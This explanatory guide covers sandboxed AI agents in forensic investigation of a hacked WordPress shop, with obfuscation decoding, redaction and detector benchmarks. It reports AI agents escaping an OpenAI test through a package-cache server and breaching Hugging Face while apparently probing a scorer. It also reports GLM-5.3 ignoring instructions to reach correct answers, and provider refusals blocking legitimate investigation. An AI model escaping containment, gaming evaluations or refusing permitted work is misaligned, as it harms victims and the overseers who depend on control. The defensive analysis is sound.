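A firewall can limit the connection to the provider's addresses, as Zeltser (2026) recommends in *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*. OpenAI similarly advises users of its coding agent, Codex, to allow only trusted domains and safe types of request. Stolen data can still get out under these limits. A request that only fetches a page can carry data in its URL, and a firewall that checks only the destination cannot distinguish the investigator's account with a provider from the intruder's. Other permitted services add to the risk. In May 2026, agents in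 an OpenAI security test got out through an internal server that cached software packages, according to Sucuri's *The Illusion of a Lock* (2026).

The alternative is to run the harness on the investigator's own computer and send commands into the lab. According to REMnux's documentation, the lab machine then needs no internet access, but malicious tool output could influence an agent running outside the lab. Because a sample may contain text meant to hijack the agent, Zeltser's checklist recommends keeping the agent in the lab, although the lab machine then needs internet access.

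Using two machines resolves most of this conflict:

```
Hosted model  <-->  Harness machine   <-->  Sealed machine
                    reaches only the        evidence copy and tools,
                    model's provider        no outside connection
```

The harness runs on a small virtual machine with no personal files, and its only tool passes commands to the sealed machine. A hijacked agent could misuse the sealed machine and send what it had read to the provider, but it would need a flaw in the harness or the firewall to do more. Similarly, UK AISI keeps its testing program, Inspect, outside the sealed environment, and Inspect sends in the commands that a model requests. AISI warns that agents inside the environment may in future try to attack Inspect's code.

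The harness should start in an empty folder instead of the evidence folder, because some agents automatically load settings files from the folder where they start. Investigators who run the model themselves can take the whole setup offline.

### What still crosses the boundary

Even when the sealed machine has no network, it still returns the output of every command to the harness. If the agent prints the code of the webshell found in the shop's photograph folder, the harness records that code and sends it to the model's provider.

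In *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux*, Zeltser explains that a Windows program being analyzed stays in the lab, while extracted text, indicators and summaries go to the AI provider. A PHP webshell is text, so printing the file sends the whole script there. The harness's record will also contain a copy, which antivirus software may quarantine.

The harness can limit how much output leaves the lab at once. Zeltser's tool server sends a summary when the output exceeds about 32 KB and keeps the full version in the lab. The harness can also mask known passwords before it forwards anything, although a simple search will miss a password that a script has encoded.

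Some output can affect the programs that receive it. Control characters can hide or rewrite lines in a terminal, so the harness should remove them. A report may also contain an image address with data embedded in it, and a program that loads images automatically can send that data out from the investigator's computer when the report is opened. It is safer to read the report as plain text and to check any commands copied from it before running them.

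### Reading a script and running it

Static analysis examines code without running it and can reveal branches of a script that no test has triggered. Dynamic analysis runs the code in a controlled environment and records what it does, such as the files it changes and the connections it attempts. This can reveal the behavior of heavily disguised code.

An agent can often learn more by reading code than a person would have time to. In *Analyzing an Obfuscated AutoIt Info-Stealer*, Zeltser describes an agent that worked out more than 50 substitutions in a disguised script. The script was designed to assemble a hidden program from fragments and start it. The agent wrote its own code to assemble the program, so it didn't have to run the malware's script. Zeltser says the analysis took about eight minutes.

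Running a webshell may show very little. The one in the shop does nothing without the right cookie. Running a harmless command through it would confirm that it works but would not show what the intruder did with it. Reading the script and searching the logs is usually more useful.

An agent may also run malware accidentally. It can check a PHP file for syntax errors with `php -l` without running the file, but if it loads the site to look up a setting, PHP runs the site's code, including any malicious additions. WP-CLI, the usual command-line tool for WordPress, loads every active plugin by default. Even with the option to skip plugins, it loads "must-use" plugins, which are kept in a special folder where an intruder can hide code. The investigator should therefore decide beforehand whether the agent may run the site's code or only read it, and give the agent a PHP interpreter only if the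 task needs one.

### Contact with the intruder's machines

The script tag in the shop's footer loads code from another machine, so reading the tag does not reveal that code. An agent might try to download it. Zeltser's *Analyzing a Trojanized Chrome Installer*, for example, describes an agent that fetched a sample directly from attacker-controlled storage.

Such a request can warn the intruder. It leaves the investigator's network address and the time in the other machine's log. If the intruder gave each victim a different web address, the request also shows which break-in someone is investigating. The intruder might then delete logs, move to another server or use a second webshell before the owner finds it.

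A command-and-control server's reply can also distort the investigation. The server may send new code, which then runs in the lab and leaves files that were never on the shop's server. If it doesn't recognize the lab's address, it may instead send something harmless, which makes the script look harmless too. An investigator who needs the outside code should download it in a separate, planned step over another connection and record the time. Often the investigator can learn enough from an existing database of malicious addresses without contacting the server.

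A simulated network lets a sample try to connect without reaching any outside machine. Zeltser's design uses two virtual machines on a private network with no internet access, one to run the sample and the other to simulate the internet. When the sample looks up a server's name, the second machine answers with its own address. It can also intercept traffic to fixed IP addresses, and a program such as INetSim then supplies a plausible reply. Many samples stall or exit if they get no reply, so even a simple one may reveal what the sample does next.

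For the shop, one machine would run the copied site and the other would record its requests. The investigator might see the footer script request a particular file, or a bot try to log in to a chat server. The simulation cannot provide the intruder's real file or commands, and a sample that checks the server's identity may reject the simulated reply. Course slides from the University of the Pacific (2022) recommend first running the malware without a network to see what it does, then adding a controlled network.

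A private network may still include the investigator's computer (the host). Zeltser notes that common virtualisation programs connect the host by default, and explains how to create a network without it. If the harness on the host needs that connection, the host's firewall should block any connection that the lab tries to open.

### Dawson's captcha plugin

*How my clients WordPress website was hacked* describes how the web developer Dawson used a simple form of isolation to investigate a client's site. Dawson had found 341 pages and an administrator account called `wp-config`, which is normally the name of a settings file. The first malicious post was dated 9 September 2025, but the account dated from 8 October, 29 days later. The posts belonged to user number 0, which did not exist.

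Dawson gave GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's most capable model, a copy of the site's files. The model could run commands and PHP in a Docker container without internet access. Dawson told it that malware had infected the site and was creating posts and accounts. Dawson asked it to find the malicious code but not yet to look for the vulnerability.

Dawson expected the search to take a couple of hours. After about 30 minutes, the model identified XWP-Captha, a plugin that claimed to check whether visitors were human. According to the model, the plugin:

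- hid itself from the list of plugins unless the visitor's browser sent a secret marker;
- created the `wp-config` administrator and hid it from the list of users;
- published posts in bulk;
- blocked some of WordPress's remote-control functions for ordinary users, but left access for anyone with a secret parameter;
- renamed common caching plugins so that they stopped working;
- restored its own versions of two important files each time the site loaded;
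- deleted any plugin folder that contained a certain cleanup tool.

The account name is the best supporting evidence, because Dawson's prompt mentioned malicious accounts without naming one, and the model found code that created an account with the same name as the one in the database. The file-restoring behaviour also explains why cleaning those files alone would have failed.

Dawson had installed the plugin, probably from a GitHub page that had since disappeared, to protect forms. The core of the plugin looked legitimate, but one line near the top loaded the additional malicious scripts. Dawson could not tell whether the code had been malicious from the start or someone had replaced it later.

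The odd dates and user number also remained unexplained. WordPress can record user 0 when code creates a post while nobody is logged in, and code can give a post any date. The malware may also have recreated the account after someone deleted it. These explanations are plausible, but Dawson does not confirm any of them.

The case shows that an agent working offline on a copy can quickly find a real malicious plugin, but not how often an agent would miss one. The model worked from a known infection and known malware behaviour, which is easier than examining a site that may be clean. Nobody ran a second model, a scanner or a human investigation for comparison, and the search covered the files but not the whole database. There was also no known attempt to escape the container, so the result is weak evidence of how strong the isolation was.

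### Preparing and discarding the environment

Apart from the evidence, the analysis machine should contain nothing that the investigator would mind losing or exposing. The evidence may include the shop's current database password and other working keys. The owner should replace these, but an intruder who still has access to the server can read the replacements too, so the sealed network has to protect the credentials in the evidence until the server is clean.

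Before loading the evidence, the investigator should:

- create the machine from a clean image and take a snapshot;
- leave out personal accounts, login keys, browser sessions and the key for the hosted model;
- switch off shared folders, the shared clipboard, drag-and-drop and access to USB devices;
- patch the host and check that the sealed machine cannot reach the internet, the office network or the live shop.

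According to the University of the Pacific's slides, malware is most likely to escape through human error, such as running a sample in the wrong window. The slides suggest giving the malware machine an ugly background colour so that nobody confuses it with the host.

When the analysis is finished, the investigator should:

- copy out only the findings, the harness's record and any sample that others need, with samples in a password-protected archive;
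- check that these files open correctly on another machine, without running the samples;
- delete the machine's disks, snapshots and saved memory, all of which may contain customers' data;
- cancel the model key and any other temporary credentials used for the case;
- start the next case from the clean image, never from the used machine.

If there is any sign that something escaped the virtual machine, deleting the machine is not enough, and the investigator should disconnect the host, preserve its logs and reinstall it before using it again.

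## Hosted or self-run models: refusals and confidential evidence

A sealed analysis machine protects everything around it, but the harness still has to send the evidence to a model. If a provider hosts that model, its safety filter may block the material because it resembles an attack. The provider also receives any passwords and customer data that the agent prints. Investigators can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines. A self-run model needs expensive hardware, though, and someone has to set it up before the incident.

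### Why evidence looks like an attack

Providers train their models to decline harmful requests, and many also scan the models' input and output with separate programs called classifiers. Neither safeguard can verify who owns a server. Suppose the agent in the shop prints the webshell's code and the model has to work out which commands the script accepts. An intruder who had bought the script would need the same answer to use it. The code, the commands in the log and the address of the command-and-control server are the same in both cases. An intruder can also give the same explanation of purpose in the prompt as an investigator would.

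Agents trigger these filters more easily than people who ask single questions, because one search of the access log may return hundreds of exploit attempts. Harnesses also usually resend the earlier part of the session at each step, so one flagged file can keep triggering the filter until someone removes it. According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), ordinary users can have Claude sort security alerts, but classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

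In an extreme case from *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate disk copies of compromised servers, Claude Opus 4.7 refused one scenario on every attempt and produced no report. The scenario involved a malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, that stole credentials and spread to other projects. The 22 other models, including the older Claude Opus 4.6, all produced reports on it, although none solved it completely. A new version of a model may therefore refuse work that the previous one attempted.

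### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, ran into this problem during an intrusion in July 2026. Its first report, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on 16 July, before the company knew who was responsible. Its second, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July and traced the attack to an AI agent that OpenAI had been testing.

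Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the second report's summary. The agent was taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It escaped from OpenAI's test environment through an unknown flaw in a server that cached software packages. It then took over a code-running service on another company's infrastructure and used it to send Hugging Face malicious dataset configurations. One configuration made a processing server return its local files, including passwords and access tokens, and another made the server run the agent's code.

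The agent then collected more credentials and moved into Hugging Face's internal systems. The only customer content it opened was five datasets that appeared to contain the test's challenges and solutions. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets.

The investigators first sent the attack logs to hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The first report doesn't name the models, but ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of the second report, identifies them as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines.

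The analysis went roughly as follows:

1. **Recovering the log.** While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agent's own logs from the outside base.
2. **Matching the sources.** The investigators linked those entries to shell commands and compared them with the company's own server logs. They recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.
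3. **Decoding.** The agent had split its data into pieces, compressed them and scrambled them with XOR, an operation that combines each byte with part of a key. Applying the same key again restores the data. The key had leaked into the logs, and with GLM-5.2 the investigators worked out the scheme and decoded most of the hidden material.
4. **Interpreting.** Analysis agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. GLM-5.2 also helped to build a tool for browsing the actions.

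According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a plain search of the logs had found only 25% of the secrets, and reproducing the encoding recovered four times as many. Without the decoding, Hugging Face could have left many stolen passwords and keys in use. Even the larger count may be incomplete, since the investigators did not decode everything.

Hugging Face says that the agents did in hours what would usually take days. This is plausible given the number of actions involved, but it is the company's own estimate, and nobody did the same work by hand for comparison. The investigators also had part of the intruder's log, which the owner of a compromised shop will rarely have. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the investigators mostly used GLM-5.2 after the intrusion, to find out what had happened, although some news reports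 credited it with defending the company.

Later evidence corrected Hugging Face's belief that the agent had come to steal the test's solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR's investigators could read the agents' written reasoning at OpenAI, whereas Hugging Face had mostly commands and their results, which are better evidence of what an intruder did than of why.

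### The case for filters and the case for access

Safety filters make it harder to use the strongest models for crime. OpenAI says its safeguards are meant to prevent data theft, the creation of malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. A provider can also watch for misuse and close an account. These protections don't apply to open-weight models. A security specialist quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) warned that attackers can run GLM-5.2 themselves, adapt it to their targets and remain invisible to any provider. In Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security company Irregular reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three.

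Responders object that blocked requests delay investigators during an incident, while intruders can avoid the filters by using an open-weight model or bypassing a hosted model's safeguards. Hugging Face made this complaint but added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

The two positions can be reconciled. Filters still matter when hosted models are much stronger than the ones attackers can download, which is also when investigators most need access to the hosted models. Providers cannot tell from the text of a request who should have that access, so Anthropic and OpenAI now check the identity of the person or organisation instead.

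### Verified access in late 2026

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis. The higher tiers are for authorised attacks on systems, so an investigator of compromised servers does not need them. Defense Access is open to security teams, other employees who regularly do security work, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software and individual researchers. All applicants need a paid plan and must describe their security work. Individuals show a government photo ID, and organisations also give their registration details.

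Organisations must also confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the rules will require phishing-resistant authentication and ban long-lived keys. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days.

By default, approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems. A security firm that investigates the shop for its owner needs a second approval, which takes about another week, and must name a company officer who signs off. The same rule seems to apply to a freelance developer who cleans a client's site, as Dawson did. The shop's owner could apply directly, but may not count as someone who regularly does security work. Anthropic says even approved users may have requests refused or blocked.

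OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April, OpenAI added tiers for people who give further proof that they are defenders. Companies can request access for a whole team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyse compiled programs for signs of malware. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that OpenAI was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's usage policies still apply to these users.

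Someone who applies on the day of a break-in may therefore wait two days or more before the analysis starts. A hosting company or security firm can apply in advance, but most small site owners won't, so they depend on a firm that has already done so.

### Comparing the two

| | Hosted model | Self-run model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Includes the strongest models | Can come close, but usually only with very large models |
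| Refusals | The model or a classifier may block a step, even with verified access | No provider's classifier, though the model may still refuse |
| Cost | A charge for each use and no special hardware | Hardware to buy or rent, and staff time to maintain it |
| Retention of data | Depends on the provider's terms | The investigator decides |
| Credentials and personal data | The provider receives whatever the agent prints | They stay in-house if the harness has no other outside connection |
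| Readiness | An account takes minutes, verified access takes days | Slow to set up during an incident, quick if it is already running |

The gap in capability between hosted and self-run models can be small. Fortune (2026) cited reports that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 when it came out in June, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Refusals also make hosted models less useful. In SecRespond, Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest detection average, 79.0%, but that figure excludes the scenario it refused. Counting the refusal as zero would lower its average to 71.1%, below the 76.3% of the open-weight GLM-5.1.

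The hardware is a bigger obstacle for most investigators. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Hugging Face ran a quantised version, which stores each number less precisely to save memory. Even at four bits per parameter, the model alone would take about 375 GB, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Smaller models fit on cheaper machines, but they may not be able to do the same work.

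Renting a server with enough memory avoids buying one, but it puts the evidence on another company's machine. Using GLM-5.2 through a hosting company has the same drawback, and that company may add its own filters.

A self-run model also needs as much supervision as a hosted one. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 probably resists attempts to hijack an agent better than other open-weight models, but less well than the American hosted models it tested. An organisation that switches to running its own model therefore has to keep the limits on tools, permissions and network access.

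### What the provider receives

An agent can print the shop's passwords, customer details and working session cookies without being asked for them, for example by opening the configuration file. In the European Union, the shop would normally need a data-processing contract with the provider before sending it customers' data. A security firm may also have promised its client that no third party will see the evidence.

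Verified access can get an organisation past the filter, but it can also make this problem worse, because Anthropic's programme requires data retention so that Anthropic can detect misuse. By default, the programme also requires that people can review anything the automated checks flag, and forensic evidence is likely to trigger those checks. Organisations that already have an exemption from retention can keep it for internal work, and Anthropic plans an option for storing the data in a customer's own cloud.

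Hugging Face's investigation avoided this because neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company. The shop could reasonably compromise by giving a hosted model only scripts that contain no secrets and keeping the database and logs for a self-run model. If the owner has no self-run model, the remaining option is to remove the sensitive data before giving the rest to a hosted one.

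### Redaction, and the evidence it can destroy

Redaction means replacing sensitive values before the harness sends the text. Suppose the shop's server records cookies in its log, which most servers do not do by default. Three requests might look like this:

```
03:02:11  203.0.113.44   GET /photos/img_204.php   cookie=ZWNobyAx
03:02:19  198.51.100.7   GET /admin/orders         cookie=8b1f60d2
03:02:40  203.0.113.44   GET /admin/orders         cookie=8b1f60d2
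```

The first request goes to the webshell. The third comes from the same address as the first but uses the administrator's cookie from the second, so the intruder has probably stolen the administrator's session. If a redaction tool replaces every address with `[IP]` and every cookie with `[SECRET]`, the second and third lines differ only in their times, and the log no longer contains evidence of the theft.

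Consistent labels preserve the connection:

```
03:02:11  IP-1   GET /photos/img_204.php   cookie=VALUE-1
03:02:19  IP-2   GET /admin/orders         cookie=VALUE-2
03:02:40  IP-1   GET /admin/orders         cookie=VALUE-2
```

The agent can now see that IP-1 reused VALUE-2, but not that VALUE-1 was a command. `ZWNobyAx` is "echo 1" in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits. The command makes the webshell print the number 1. Intruders use such harmless commands to check that a webshell works. A tool that masks every long random-looking string may also remove the encoded body of the webshell.

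Redaction can also miss encoded secrets, as the plain search at Hugging Face did. The tool should therefore decode common formats before masking secrets, but it will still miss those hidden with an unknown key.

The investigator should redact only a separate copy, because any replacement changes the file's hash and may stop an encoded script from decoding. The list that links the replacement labels to the real values stays with the investigator, and a person checks each important finding against the original. Redaction does little to prevent refusals, because removing the attack commands that trigger the filter would also remove the evidence.

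### A test before the incident

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws the lesson that responders should not assume their tools will work on real attack material. They can find out in advance with a small test site whose implants they know:

1. **Plant the samples.** Copy an ordinary site and add a webshell, a scheduled task that restores it and a script tag in the database. Write these or substantially alter public ones, because a model may recognise a famous sample from its training. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on flaws planted in open-source code, remembered code had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined.
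2. **Add realistic evidence.** Include logs with genuine exploit attempts, made-up customers and several fake passwords, at least one of them encoded.
3. **Run the whole investigation.** Use the real harness and the normal prompts, and repeat the run several times. A single question about a webshell may pass the filter when a long session full of attack logs does not.
4. **Record the results.** Note which implants the agent found, where it refused or stopped, whether it broke any restriction, and how long the run took and what it cost.
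5. **Look for leaks.** Search everything the harness sent to the provider for the fake passwords, in both plain and encoded form.
6. **Practise the switch.** Stop the hosted model halfway and let the self-run model continue from the harness's record.

Anyone testing a hosted model should arrange verified access first, because the samples may trigger the provider's misuse checks. The test is worth repeating whenever the model, the harness or the provider's rules change. The response plan can then list the backup model, the machine it runs on and the person who can start it.

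## Decoding hidden scripts and judging whether they are malicious

Some scripts on a compromised server will be obfuscated. The agent has to decode them without running them, then decide whether the code is malicious. That decision needs care because many harmless scripts are obfuscated too.

### Layers and how to undo them

An obfuscated script still has to run, so the file usually contains the instructions for turning it back into ordinary code, and an investigator can follow them. This fails when decoding requires something that is not in the file, such as a key that the intruder sends with each request.

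| Layer | What it looks like | Does the file alone reveal the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Text written as Base64, hexadecimal digits or character numbers | Yes |
| Compression | Text packed into fewer bytes, which look random | Yes |
| Reversed or split strings | `lave` for `eval`, or an address cut into ten pieces | Yes |
| Computed function names | A name that the script assembles while it runs | Yes, unless some of the letters come from the request |
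| Encryption with the key in the file | Random-looking data next to a decryption routine | Yes, by applying the same cipher and key |
| Encryption with the key in the request | The same, but the script reads the key from a cookie or form field | Usually not |

Intruders often combine several layers of obfuscation. JavaScript obfuscators also tend to move all the text strings in a script into one list, fetch each string by number and shuffle the order of the instructions. The script tag in the shop's footer could load such code.

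Even fully decoding a webshell may not reveal what the intruder did with it. *Enhancing Webshell Detection with Deep Learning-Powered Methods* (Le, 2024) analyzes a PHP webshell called Behinder. The file contains the key and readable code that decrypts the body of each POST request and runs the result. The intruder's commands were only in those requests. An investigator who has a recording of the requests can decrypt them with the key, but ordinary access logs do not include POST bodies.

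In the cookie-controlled loaders that Microsoft examined, removing the Base64 layer exposed a second layer of obfuscation, and some versions built function names, file paths and decoding routines from pieces of the cookie values. An agent reading such a file can tell that a visitor's cookie decides which functions run, which is strong evidence of a webshell, but it cannot recover the cookie values from the file. Some of the loaders also wrote a second script to the disk when the intruder activated them, so the agent should look for that file.

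### A harmless example

This PHP script uses four of the layers in the table:

```php
<?php
$a = 'base' . (60 + 4) . '_decode';
$b = strrev('etalfnizg');
eval($b($a(strrev('=AgB2aj0wcFyO30S'))));
```

1. **Function names.** The first line after the opening tag joins three parts into `base64_decode`. The next reverses a string to get `gzinflate`, the function that unpacks compressed data. A search of the file for either name finds nothing.
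2. **Reversal.** The long string, read backwards, is `S03OyFcw0ja2BgA=`.
3. **Base64.** Decoding it gives 11 bytes, which in hexadecimal are `4b 4d ce c8 57 30 d2 36 b6 06 00`. They are still unreadable.
4. **Compression.** Unpacking the bytes gives nine characters, `echo 2+3;`.
5. **Execution.** `eval` runs those characters as PHP code, and the script prints 5.

An investigator wants the result of step 4 and must avoid step 5. The agent can write a short decoder in another language, here Python:

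```python
import base64, re, zlib

source = open('example.php').read()
hidden = re.search(r"strrev\('(=[^']+)'\)", source).group(1)
packed = base64.b64decode(hidden[::-1])
print(zlib.decompress(packed, -15))
```

The decoder finds the long string in the file, reverses it, decodes it and decompresses it (-15 selects the compression format that `gzinflate` reads). It then prints `b'echo 2+3;'`, where the `b` only marks the result as raw bytes. If the output were another obfuscated script, the agent would write another decoder for that layer.

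Replacing `eval` with `echo` and running the original script in PHP is a common but risky shortcut. Every other line still runs, and PHP can execute code without `eval`, for example through functions that call another function by name. The Python decoder performs only the steps the agent chose. It should still run on the sealed machine, with limits on its running time and output, because a few kilobytes of compressed data can unpack to gigabytes.

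### Why the agent should run a decoder

A language model can also write out the decoded text without running anything, and it is often right about simple Base64. But because it generates text that is likely to follow from what came before, a wrong result may still look like a real address or command.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador, 2026) tested whether five models, mostly from 2024, could find IP addresses hidden in code. The study hid an address in each of 336 harmless JavaScript programs and produced 12 versions with different kinds of concealment. The models were asked whether the code contained an address and what it was. They had no tools and had to reply with the answer alone. Four of the five found every address behind Base64, renamed variables, useless extra code and scrambled structure. When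 the programs encrypted the address, all five failed almost every time, even though the key and the decryption routine were in the same file.

Some wrong answers recurred often. The models gave the invented address 192.168.17.101 a total of 206 times, and the error rates suggest that nearly all of these came from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Addresses beginning with 192.168 belong to private networks, so an investigator who believed the answer would look for a second compromised machine in the shop's office.

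*SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that uses 634 real malicious scripts in JavaScript, PowerShell and VBScript. Two experts listed the web addresses, domains, IP addresses and files that an investigator could work out from each script without running it. Ten models then tried to do the same, again without tools.

Kim and colleagues scored the answers by recall, the share of the real indicators that a model found, and precision, the share of its answers that were correct. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. The best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reached an F1 score of 65.4 out of 100, with 68.6% precision and 62.4% recall.

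Recall depended heavily on how much work an indicator took to recover:

| What the model had to do | Indicators | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it directly in the code | 858 | 91.7% | 89.4% |
| Rearrange or join pieces once | 230 | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| Decode once | 85 | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Carry out two steps | 156 | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Carry out three or more steps | 21 | 19.0% | 23.8% |
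| Follow logic specific to the script | 1,230 | 35.4% | 46.1% |

The row for three or more steps is based on only 21 indicators, but the decline across the earlier rows is steady. The PHP example above needs three steps after the function names. Values that a script builds in a loop were the hardest for the strongest models.

When weaker models made mistakes, they often copied example addresses from their instructions. Stronger models more often returned a slightly wrong version of the real indicator, such as `sports.ca` for `24sports.ca`, or a believable domain that wasn't in the script. These mistakes are harder to spot, and an owner who blocks the wrong domain leaves the real one unblocked.

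The models in both studies decoded scripts by reading them. An agent that writes and runs its own decoders should do better, though neither study tested one. In the closest experiment, Kim and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, ready-made tools for decoding and joining strings. The model copied far fewer examples from its instructions, and its recall of plainly visible indicators rose from 67% to 73%. Its recall of encoded indicators fell, partly because the extra tool calls led to more unusable answers. Its recall of indicators that depended on the script's own logic stayed between 1% and 3%, even after additional training. Tools therefore reduce fabricated answers, but the model still has to work out which decoding steps to apply.

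Stronger models often write code to decode hidden scripts without being asked. *Capture the Flags* (2026) tested agents on security puzzles, and they recognised compressed code and wrote scripts to unpack it. With one form of heavy obfuscation, they made nearly twice as many tool calls as with the original code. Hugging Face's investigators also recovered most of the stolen secrets only after reproducing the intruder's encoding in code.

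The decoder should read the hidden string from the file, as the Python example does, because a model that copies the string into its own code may change a character. *CHASE* (2026), a system of agents that examines malicious Python packages, treats long random strings as something models are prone to get wrong, so its tools handle them without passing them through the model where possible. It has separate tools for common encodings and a sandbox with a one-minute limit for code that needs more complicated decoding.

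Agents also rewrite obfuscated code into a cleaner version with sensible names, which is useful but needs checking. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested this on programs decompiled from machine code. On programs padded with false branches, Qwen2.5-Coder made the code much easier to read, but the score for preserving its meaning rose only from 71.0% to 73.3%. Early results in *Stage-Supervised Latent Reasoning for Single-Shot JavaScript Deobfuscation* (2026) suggest that models rewrite code more faithfully if they learn from each intermediate stage of a conventional decoder.

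A reviewer can repeat each decoding step from the harness's record. A quicker check for a Base64 layer is to encode the result again, which should give back the original string.

### Tools and inference in the REMnux session

The REMnux session by Zeltser, the eight-minute analysis mentioned earlier, also shows how the work divides between conventional tools and the model. The sample was a 4.2 MB Windows installer, not a web script, but it combined several layers in a similar way. The agent made more than 30 tool calls:

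1. **First scan.** One call started 16 analysis tools, which took 51 seconds. They identified a self-extracting archive and signs of AutoIt, a Windows scripting language.
2. **Unpacking.** An ordinary archive program extracted nine files with meaningless names.
3. **Reading the script.** One of the files was a batch script, a list of Windows commands. It assigned single letters to variables with names such as `Toolbox` and `Pointing`, and then built commands from them. The model worked out these substitutions by reading.
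4. **Rebuilding the program.** The decoded commands wrote the two letters that begin every Windows program, removed a marker from one file and joined it to three others. The agent reproduced these steps in Python and obtained a 1.1 MB program.
5. **Second scan.** The tools examined the new program for 427 seconds and reported 22 matches with known malware patterns.

The two scans took a total of 478 seconds, just under eight minutes, so they account for nearly all of the reported time. That figure may not include the model's reasoning time.

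The model's main contribution was in steps 3 and 4. It decoded the substitutions without running code, but the Python reconstruction provided a check, because joining the fragments would probably not have produced a valid Windows program if the model had misread the commands.

The conclusion that the program steals information has weaker support. For example, the evidence for keylogging is a match with a pattern for keyloggers, and nobody ran the program to see whether it recorded keystrokes. Zeltser warns that these labels are only indicative. The program's encrypted settings also remained unread after the session, and the published indicators are two file hashes, with no command-and-control server address. An investigator could search other machines for the two files but would not know which connections to block.

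A report on the shop's webshell should make the same distinction between observation and inference. Anyone can rerun the decoder and confirm the code it printed, but the claim that the intruder used that code to steal orders needs evidence from the logs.

### From readable code to a verdict

Obfuscation alone is poor evidence of malice. Companies that sell plugins often scramble their code to protect licences or prevent tampering. Calls to risky functions are only slightly better evidence, since a backup plugin may need to run system commands and an image plugin may need to decode Base64.

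The agent learns more by checking whether a visitor can control what the code does. It can trace each value from where it enters the script, such as a cookie or form field, to where the script uses it. A licence check might decode a fixed string from its own file and run it, which looks suspicious but gives visitors no control. The shop's webshell, by contrast, runs whatever arrives in a cookie. Some legitimate administration tools also run commands from a form, so the agent has to check whether they require a login and whether the owner installed them. It should not rely on comments in the code instead of tracing the values, because the intruder may have written them.

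The agent should be able to answer "malicious", "harmless" or "undecided", and name the lines that support its answer. Without "undecided", it will have to guess about any script whose decryption key arrived in a request.

### How well detectors find webshells

Three studies measured how well models and other programs separate webshells from harmless PHP files. Recall is the share of webshells that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged files that are webshells.

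*Can LLMs Handle WebShell Detection?* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on 26,594 PHP scripts, of which 4,929 were webshells. Given the plain files, GPT-4 raised no false alarms but found only 85.98% of the webshells. The smallest model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, found all of them, but only 18.65% of the scripts it flagged were webshells. Webshells made up 18.5% of the collection, so the model was flagging almost every script.

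Length was part of the problem. The longest webshell came to about 1.39 million tokens, the word fragments that models read, and cutting a file to fit may remove the malicious part. Han and colleagues therefore selected the code in three steps:

1. **Find risky functions.** They searched for PHP functions in six groups, such as those that run system commands, run text as code or contact other machines. Webshells contained 22.76 such calls on average, and harmless files 0.74.
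2. **Cut out the surroundings.** They took a stretch of code around each call and merged stretches that overlapped. If there was room left in the model's input, they added other parts of the file.
3. **Add one similar example.** They gave the model one labelled script that used risky functions in a similar way.

To choose the example, they scored each type of function by how much more common it was in webshells than in harmless files. They then compared the code around the calls in two scripts:

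```
weight of a type  =  its score / the sum of all scores
similarity        =  sum over all types of
                     (weight x similarity of the code around those calls)
```

The second step raised GPT-4's recall to 96.82%, and the example raised it to 98.71%, still without false alarms. With a randomly chosen example instead, GPT-4's precision fell to 65.58%.

The method looks for the names of risky functions, so on real servers it can miss loaders like those Microsoft described, which assemble those names only when they run. An agent should therefore decode a script before selecting the relevant code.

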